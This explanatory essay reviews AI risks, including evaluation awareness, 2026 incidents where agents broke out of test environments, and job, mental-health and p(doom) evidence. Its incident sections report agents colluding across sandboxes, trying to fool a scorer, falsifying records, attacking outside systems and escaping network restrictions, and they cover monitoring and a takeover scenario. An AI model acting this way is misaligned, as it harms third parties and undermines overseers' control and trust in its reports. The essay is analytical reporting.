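If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testers can underestimate how often it will misbehave in real work. Suppose they run 1,000 scenarios and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. It misbehaves in about 10 of those runs (1%) and in 20 of the other 40 (50%), so the testers report a rate of 3%. In real work, where the model rarely suspects a test, it might misbehave half the time. A model that misbehaved in 3% of cases everywhere would get the same test result. Testers could try to tell these models apart by looking only at the runs without suspicion, but there would be few of them, and a model may not write down everything it suspects.

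Experiments suggest that models behave worse when they believe they are not being tested. In one version of the blackmail test, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Amodei also reports that a model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was testing it.

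A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because an attack on an imaginary victim seems harmless. This contributed to several of the accidents of 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

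Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely, and was not supposed to communicate with the others. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). It summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations to which OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts. The two organisations took no payment, but their agreement let them examine only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards.

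Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to obtain the hidden data for any task. They kept going because they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the data. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack.

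Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. Some falsified records of their actions, though the investigators found only small, obvious attempts at this. One agent noted that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but continued when another agent, which had no authority to do so, gave it permission. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

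The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected login details. OpenAI (2026) reported that they also used four accounts at other online services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know how serious this was.

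OpenAI says the behaviour may have come partly from training. A training run that contributed to the main model in the attack had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. MacDiarmid and colleagues produced a similar result on purpose.

OpenAI restricted access to that model, isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff receive a top-level alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.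 But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, so detecting that attack was an easier test than the next real incident would be.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of incidents besides the July attack. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

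### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the newest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability, at which its own rules committed it to pausing. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

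The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On September 20, an agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. Its searches returned nothing useful, so it looked for and found a gap in the network restrictions. It then contacted a public chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and sent 18 requests for help with the task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

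The requests did no known damage. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* adds that the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. So a penalty does not guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits, at least while it is still learning.

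OpenAI stopped all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it could confirm that it had closed the gap. It abandoned the model involved, added a second layer of network blocking and allowed web requests only to approved sites. In August, OpenAI had said it was still working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the weekend of September 19 and 20. Outsiders still cannot be sure how much happened that weekend.

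### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in 141,006 test runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were looking for hidden data in invented companies, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. But they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, and they attacked real companies instead.

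| Model | What it did | Harm | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its invented target | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of company data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package on a public site | 15 real systems ran it within about an hour, and Claude got into a security company's systems | Saw that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
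| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against seeing a trend in three unplanned cases. The Mythos 5 case is the most troubling. The model had to open real accounts to publish its package, and at one point it tried to raise money for a phone number. A person doing this would probably have realised that the exercise had gone wrong.

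Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The company halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and promised continuous monitoring and an outside review by METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts uncovered a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

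Meta disclosed a similar breach on August 5. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a flaw in another company's service after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access. The model reportedly altered the company's internal systems. Meta did not name the company or say when the test took place. Irregular said the cause was the same fault that Anthropic had reported a week earlier. It denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox and promised to publish advice on safer testing.

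Anthropic described its July cases as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment. In August it told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Another case that month cast doubt on this claim. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so a faulty setting did not cause what followed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused. Anthropic later said that it was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of Mythos 5 among the models in its own four incidents, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

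### The false murder tip

A model can cause trouble without hacking skills. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, told Philadelphia police through a public website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, but the website did not describe a suspect.

Anthropic had told the model to invent sample tasks on random web pages and carry them out. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* explains that the instructions forbade the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not mention submitting forms. The model apparently treated anything not on the list as permitted.

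A spam filter caught the model's fake murder tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and cut off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. After Anthropic's breaches, the White House required AI companies to report and correct security incidents.

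Other Claude models had sent forms to government agencies. The State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications from an Anthropic agent and processed none of them, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). These cases did little harm, but the law professor who wrote PhillyVoice's article calculates that if agents carried out a million tasks a day and made such a mistake once in 10,000, they would make about 100 mistakes a day.

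### Early forms of catastrophe, or ordinary faults?

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In that earlier cheating, a single agent might alter a test so that it would pass. In the July attack, more than 1,000 agents divided up work, made sacrifices for the group and tried to hide what they had done. Cotra expects that within six months agents could be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them and gradually take over the company's research. She fears that agents that hid more carefully would not give such a clear warning.

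Others see familiar faults. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Software has found unintended shortcuts for years, and in this case developers had told it to attack targets in badly sealed environments. Computer scientist Cal Newport blames OpenAI's sloppiness and sees no surprising new ability. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group points out that the models set no goals of their own and that OpenAI could still shut them down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

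OpenAI's figures give this view some support. When it repeated the test with the instructions and controls that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Better-sealed test environments would have prevented the cases at Anthropic and Meta, and clearer instructions would probably have prevented the false murder tip.

Mitchell's explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's agents. Their task in July was to break into particular programs, and some agents recognised that Hugging Face was not one of the targets. The agent that escaped in September had no hacking task. Some of the July agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, and it happened without any survival instinct or hatred of people.

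Yet Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. As she acknowledges, the agents made little effort to hide from people. They were trying to raise their test scores, and they ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. The incidents are therefore good evidence that training can produce agents that seek access nobody gave them, but little evidence that such agents could overcome people trying to stop them.

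People may not always be able to shut agents down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, foresees agents that have no owner and whose software is spread over too many places for anyone to shut them down, Axios reported. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would let Congress switch off models that threaten the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The bill would be of little use against agents spread that widely.

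People also have to notice an agent before they can stop it. Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI did, reporters exposed the German case, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. There have probably been more incidents than are known. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically. It also wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

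## Evidence on jobs, users and human purpose

AI could hurt people by taking over their work or changing how they think and spend their time, even without an attack, accident or seizure of power. Today's chatbots can already mislead a vulnerable user or do a student's homework, and employers may already be hiring fewer young people because of AI. Permanent mass unemployment, and the loss of purpose that might follow, would require systems that can do nearly all human work.

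### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He had in mind fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. His January 2026 essay repeats the forecast about entry-level jobs but says that AI will "disrupt" them, which is a looser claim because a job can change without disappearing. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

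Amodei knows that earlier machines did not cause lasting mass unemployment. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Better ploughs made farmers more productive, threshing machines took over parts of their work, and combine harvesters eventually did nearly all of it. People moved to factories and later to offices, and wages rose. He would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, for four reasons:

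- Speed: in two years, AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers. People cannot retrain that quickly.
- Breadth: entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities. If a machine disrupted one of these fields, workers could move to the other two, but AI may disrupt all three and then learn whatever new jobs appear.
- Effect by ability: AI seems to overtake less able workers first and then work its way up. Retraining helps somebody whose skill is out of date, but not somebody whom AI outperforms at almost all mental work. Amodei fears that such people could become an "underclass" with very low wages or no work.
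- Quick filling of gaps: people often keep their jobs because a machine leaves something for them to do. AI companies look for these gaps and train the next model to fill them. Image generators, for example, soon stopped drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers.

Breadth matters most, because only a machine that can also do the new jobs could leave people with no work to move into. A fast transition is painful but, as Amodei says, does not stop employment from recovering. His claim about ability has the least support, since his main example is programming and current models can fail at tasks that ordinary workers find easy.

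### New work, slow adoption and human contact

Economists who expect less disruption often cite William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. By the same reasoning, if AI made lawyers more productive, legal help would become cheaper and more people would buy it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei used this argument himself in May 2026. He said that if AI did 90% of a job, people could spend all their time on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done.

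Whether lawyers would all keep their jobs depends on demand. If each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, the profession needs ten times as many cases to employ everyone. If cheaper services bring in only five times as many, half the lawyers are surplus. Farming lost jobs because people did not eat ten times as much when food became cheap. Jevons's effect may therefore protect some professions and not others, and within a law firm it may protect senior partners but not the junior lawyers who used to review documents.

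Surplus workers might find new kinds of work. At the same event, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that capitalist societies are very good at creating new jobs. He is right about the past, but no earlier machine could learn as many different jobs as Amodei expects AI to learn. In May, Amodei conceded that the economy usually adapts but warned that AI might strain it more than earlier technologies did. By June he was again saying that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

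Slow adoption is a better-documented reason for calm. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* estimates that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office administration, but actual use of Claude falls well short of that. Amodei's forecast already includes some delay. He expects powerful AI in much less than five years but allows up to five for disruption, because companies take time to change. He also expects start-ups to help slower companies adopt AI or to drive them out of business.

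People may also prefer to deal with other people. Amodei is less sure of his answer here. He says that some people find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his sister preferred Claude's bedside manner to her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy. These anecdotes show that some people will choose AI even for intimate matters. Others will keep paying for a human teacher or musician, but their demand would have to support almost the whole workforce. Amodei also doubts that physical work will stay safe from automation for long, because AI could speed up the development of robots.

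### Keeping a job at a lower wage

The principle of comparative advantage implies that people could keep working even if AI were better at everything. The division of work depends on how much of one task a worker gives up by doing another.

Suppose a person can write one contract or advise one client in an hour, while an AI system on rented computers can write 100 contracts or advise ten clients. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten contracts for every client it advises, while the person gives up only one. A firm with limited computing power therefore does best if the AI writes the contracts and the person advises the clients.

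The person keeps a job, but the price of computing now limits the wage. One hour of AI could replace ten hours of the person's advice, so the firm will not pay the person more than a tenth of the cost of an AI hour. Suppose the person earned $30 an hour before AI and pays $1,500 a month in rent:

| Cost of an AI hour | Highest wage the firm will pay | Hours of work needed to pay the rent |
|---|---|---|
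| $500 | $50 | 30 |
| $300 | $30 | 50 |
| $50 | $5 | 300 |

The person need not lose anything if AI is expensive, but if it is cheap, a month's rent takes 300 hours of work, more than most people work in a month. The person is not poorer in every way, because an hour's pay still buys one consultation and now buys ten contracts instead of one. It buys less housing because AI cannot make land as cheaply as it makes contracts.

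Amodei adds that small costs could end the arrangement. If managing an employee costs $6 an hour and their work is worth $5, the firm will not take them even for free. This would be much more likely if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, as he imagines. Comparative advantage protects people most when companies want more computing power than data centres can supply, because the price of computing power then stays high and wages can too.

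### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence that AI may already be reducing employment comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with.

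They found no widespread loss of jobs. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment had grown by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations and by about 6% overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

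Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to have Claude do tasks for them, and the researchers found no similar pattern where people mainly use it to help them work. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through experience, which beginners have had little time to acquire.

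European figures are similar in some ways. The German research institute ifo found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo* (2026). Total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. In France, Bertheau's *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Yet Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that total staff at French firms that use AI heavily had changed much as it had at other firms.

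### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

None of these studies proves that AI caused the decline. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Young people may also have suffered from remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, or from disrupted schooling.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

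| Adjustment | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, which could be due to chance |

Interest rates explain almost nothing in this test, although the measure comes from data before 2020 and may fit office work poorly. Overhiring by technology companies does not fully explain the gap either, because the gap remains when the researchers exclude those companies or all computing jobs. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but they had lost that advantage by November 2022, and young people's employment in them kept falling behind for more than three years afterward.

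Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Graduates tend to work in occupations exposed to AI, so something else that hurt graduates could look like an effect of AI. But AI might hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, and adjusting for education would then hide part of its effect. The researchers therefore treat the two estimates, 18 points and 9 points, as a range.

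ADP's clients may also not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, and the survey result could be due to chance. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the decline, mainly because the gap is largest where people use AI to automate work, but how much of it AI caused is unknown.

### Studies that find no general effect

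In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at national survey data for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

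This result can be consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, but exposed occupations have one fewer young worker. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. The graduate may still earn and learn less in the shop, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

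Eurofound, a European Union research agency, found no disproportionate effect of AI on young people across the EU's 27 countries, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% among people aged 15 to 29, and from 10.2% to 8.9% among those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional drop. But the younger group includes both students with summer jobs and 29-year-olds with years of experience, so an effect on people in their first office job might not be visible in the group's overall rate.

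Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale examined the mix of occupations across the whole American labour market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable. An update in October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against mass displacement, but a study of all workers can easily miss a change among beginners, who are a small part of the workforce.

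Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also disagrees with his chief executive about the near future. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports McCrory's finding that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. No occupation had all of its tasks covered by Claude. In July he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, though he acknowledged weaker hiring of young people and said recursive self-improvement could change that forecast. Fairlie and Wu note that Altman has also said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

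### Official figures and Amodei's forecast

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and 178,000 people left the workforce and so no longer counted as unemployed, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The economy had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, more than in 2025 but fewer than the 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024.

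These totals are a poor guide to AI's effect. Older workers are retiring and immigration is restricted, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Spending on AI has also created jobs in factories and construction, which could hide losses elsewhere.

Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so he could still be right. But unemployment is far below 10%, and entry-level work has declined much more slowly than his forecast requires. The shortfall in the payroll data grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and AI may not have caused all of it. For his forecast to come true, AI's effect on jobs would have to accelerate, which could happen if models keep improving or companies adopt them faster.

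### What much more capable AI could do to wages

Data on today's models cannot show what AGI would do to jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's own institute, models three scenarios up to 2030 in which AI automates a growing share of mental work and displaced workers must look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth, and knowledge workers suffer only when growth is faster than any in history.

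In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). If income without AI is 100, workers receive 60. With AI, they receive 45% of 133, which is also about 60. Investors get the whole gain, and workers who lose their jobs could be much worse off even though workers' total income has not changed. Taxes could share out the gain, but concentrated wealth may give its owners the political power to resist them.

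Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, goes much further. He thinks nearly everyone will very likely become permanently unemployable and that broadly superhuman AI could arrive around the end of 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026). He expects people to lose their jobs, move briefly into new ones and then find almost no work left. This is a forecast about superhuman AI, so low unemployment in 2026 does not refute it. The comparative-advantage example suggests a somewhat different outcome, in which people can still find work but it pays too little to live on.

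### Attachment, delusions and self-harm

Amodei considers harm to chatbot users an indirect effect of powerful AI, but he sees early signs of it in suicides, romantic relationships with AI and "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. He wonders whether most people could become addicted to AI, whether it could found a religion with millions of converts, or whether people might let it tell them what to do and say at every moment. He writes that such a life might go well but would lack freedom and pride in achievement. Suleyman worries about the same kind of attachment to AI that seems conscious.

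The best-known cases involve Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. She argued that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it and had failed to protect him when he was in distress. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. That November, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No court in those cases decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

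Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They say ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his distress from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Because the conversations lasted for months, both claims about what ChatGPT told him could be true.

A transcript that shows a chatbot responding badly to someone in danger is reason enough to fix the chatbot. But people who are already desperate may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so transcripts cannot show what would have happened without it. Lawsuits also bring the worst cases to light and leave out anyone a chatbot persuaded to seek help.

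In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that meant roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many vulnerable people therefore depend on the quality of ChatGPT's answers, but the figures are not evidence that it made anybody ill, since suicidal thoughts and psychosis were common long before chatbots.

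Chatbots could plausibly contribute to delusions because training on people's ratings, which worries Hinton, can teach them to please their users. A chatbot may then agree with a false belief that a friend would question. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Doctors have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, but case reports cannot show how often this happens or whether the same people would have become ill anyway.

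Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI tested dependence more directly in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to different kinds of voice, text and conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

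These harms don't require AGI. A more capable system could make them worse by understanding each user better and being more persuasive, or it could notice distress sooner and respond well. Which happens would depend largely on whether its developer rewarded it for keeping people talking.

### Weakened skills and judgement

Another present danger is that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the ability to do it themselves, or never acquire it. The young people Altman described, who cannot make a decision without ChatGPT, are an example.

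The causal evidence on learning is stronger. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. Other students used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of simply revealing the answers. They did even better in practice and showed little or no harm in the exam. The harm therefore came from how students used AI, and a fairly simple design change prevented most of it.

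Experienced professionals may also lose skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious tissue. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies done without the AI. This is weaker evidence than the Turkish trial because patients were not randomly assigned, and the later patients or the doctors' workload may have differed.

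In Anthropic's research on its own staff, some engineers said they missed parts of writing code, and some reported fewer chances to mentor others. One said that junior colleagues brought questions less often because they now asked Claude. These are impressions from people at one unusual company, and they do not show that anyone's skills have declined.

Experienced workers seem to be safer from AI partly because of what they learned as beginners. If companies hire fewer beginners, and those beginners learn less from their colleagues, there may be too few experts in 10 or 20 years to notice when AI is wrong. An individual company has little reason to prevent this, because it would have to spend money training beginners who may leave for a competitor. More reliable AI would make the loss of skill matter less from day to day, but would leave people less able to take over if it failed or to challenge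 its decisions.

### Purpose when work is no longer needed

Both Hassabis and Amodei ask where people would find purpose if AI could do everything better. Amodei is fairly hopeful. He writes that people don't need to be the best at something to find it meaningful, and that they can devote themselves to stories and projects they love. He says society would have to stop linking people's worth to the economic value they produce, and admits that it might handle this badly.

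Chess partly supports his view, because millions of people still enjoy the game long after computers overtook the best players. But few of those people have depended on chess for a living or for their place in society.

A trial in a refugee camp offers more direct evidence about paid work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had very few opportunities to work. They randomly gave some a simple job, some the same money without a job, and some neither. The job improved people's mental health considerably more than the money alone. Most of those who had worked were willing to work another week without pay. A basic income might therefore replace people's wages but not everything else they get from work.

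The refugees had lost their homes and had little else to do, so the result may exaggerate how much people in a rich and peaceful country would miss their jobs. Many pensioners live contentedly without a job, but they can look back on a working life, unlike a young person who has never been needed. Such a loss of purpose would require AI close to AGI to become widespread, but a graduate who cannot find a first job may already feel some of it.

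## Surveys, forecasts and personal estimates of catastrophe

People who worry about AI often estimate the probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe, a figure informally called p(doom). There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so researchers have surveyed specialists, run forecasting tournaments and polled the public. The answers range from almost zero to almost certain, partly because people disagree a great deal and partly because they have often answered different questions.

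### Personal estimates

Axios collected several well-known estimates in September 2026. The table adds where and when each person gave their estimate, what outcome they meant and what period it covered.

| Person | Estimate | Occasion | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99% to 99.99%, depending on who reports it | Several, including Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2024 | Existential catastrophe | Fridman asked about the next 100 years |
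| Elon Musk | About 20% | Joe Rogan's podcast, February 2025 | Annihilation | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Logan Bartlett's podcast, October 2023 | Something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | BBC radio, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Post on X, September 2026 | AI killing all humans | 10 years |
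| Yann LeCun | None | Quoted by Axios, September 2026 | "Doom", which he calls much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | None given |

These numbers are hard to compare because they refer to very different outcomes. Amodei included harm from people misusing AI and from conflicts caused by AI, and a catastrophe in his sense could leave survivors. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News. Amodei could therefore give a higher figure than Hubinger and still think extinction less likely.

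Lists of estimates often omit such differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, introduces its list with a figure for extinction and gives Paul Christiano's estimate as 46%. But Christiano published that number in April 2023 as his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die within those ten years at 20%. The review does include a warning that people define "doom" differently.

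Researchers who decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe can still have an estimate attributed to them. LeCun said that any estimate was a wild guess, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes his probability as "effectively zero".

The estimates are not independent. Hinton said in 2024 that his own view was above 50%, but that he gave 10% to 20% to take account of people who worried less. In March 2024, Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton's 10% to 20%, so treating their estimates as separate partly counts the same opinion twice. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

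### Converting one estimate into another

Some of the differences between estimates disappear when they are converted to the same time period. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, and the risk is the same each year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then 90% over the decade and 0.9^(1/10), or 98.95%, in any one year, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%.

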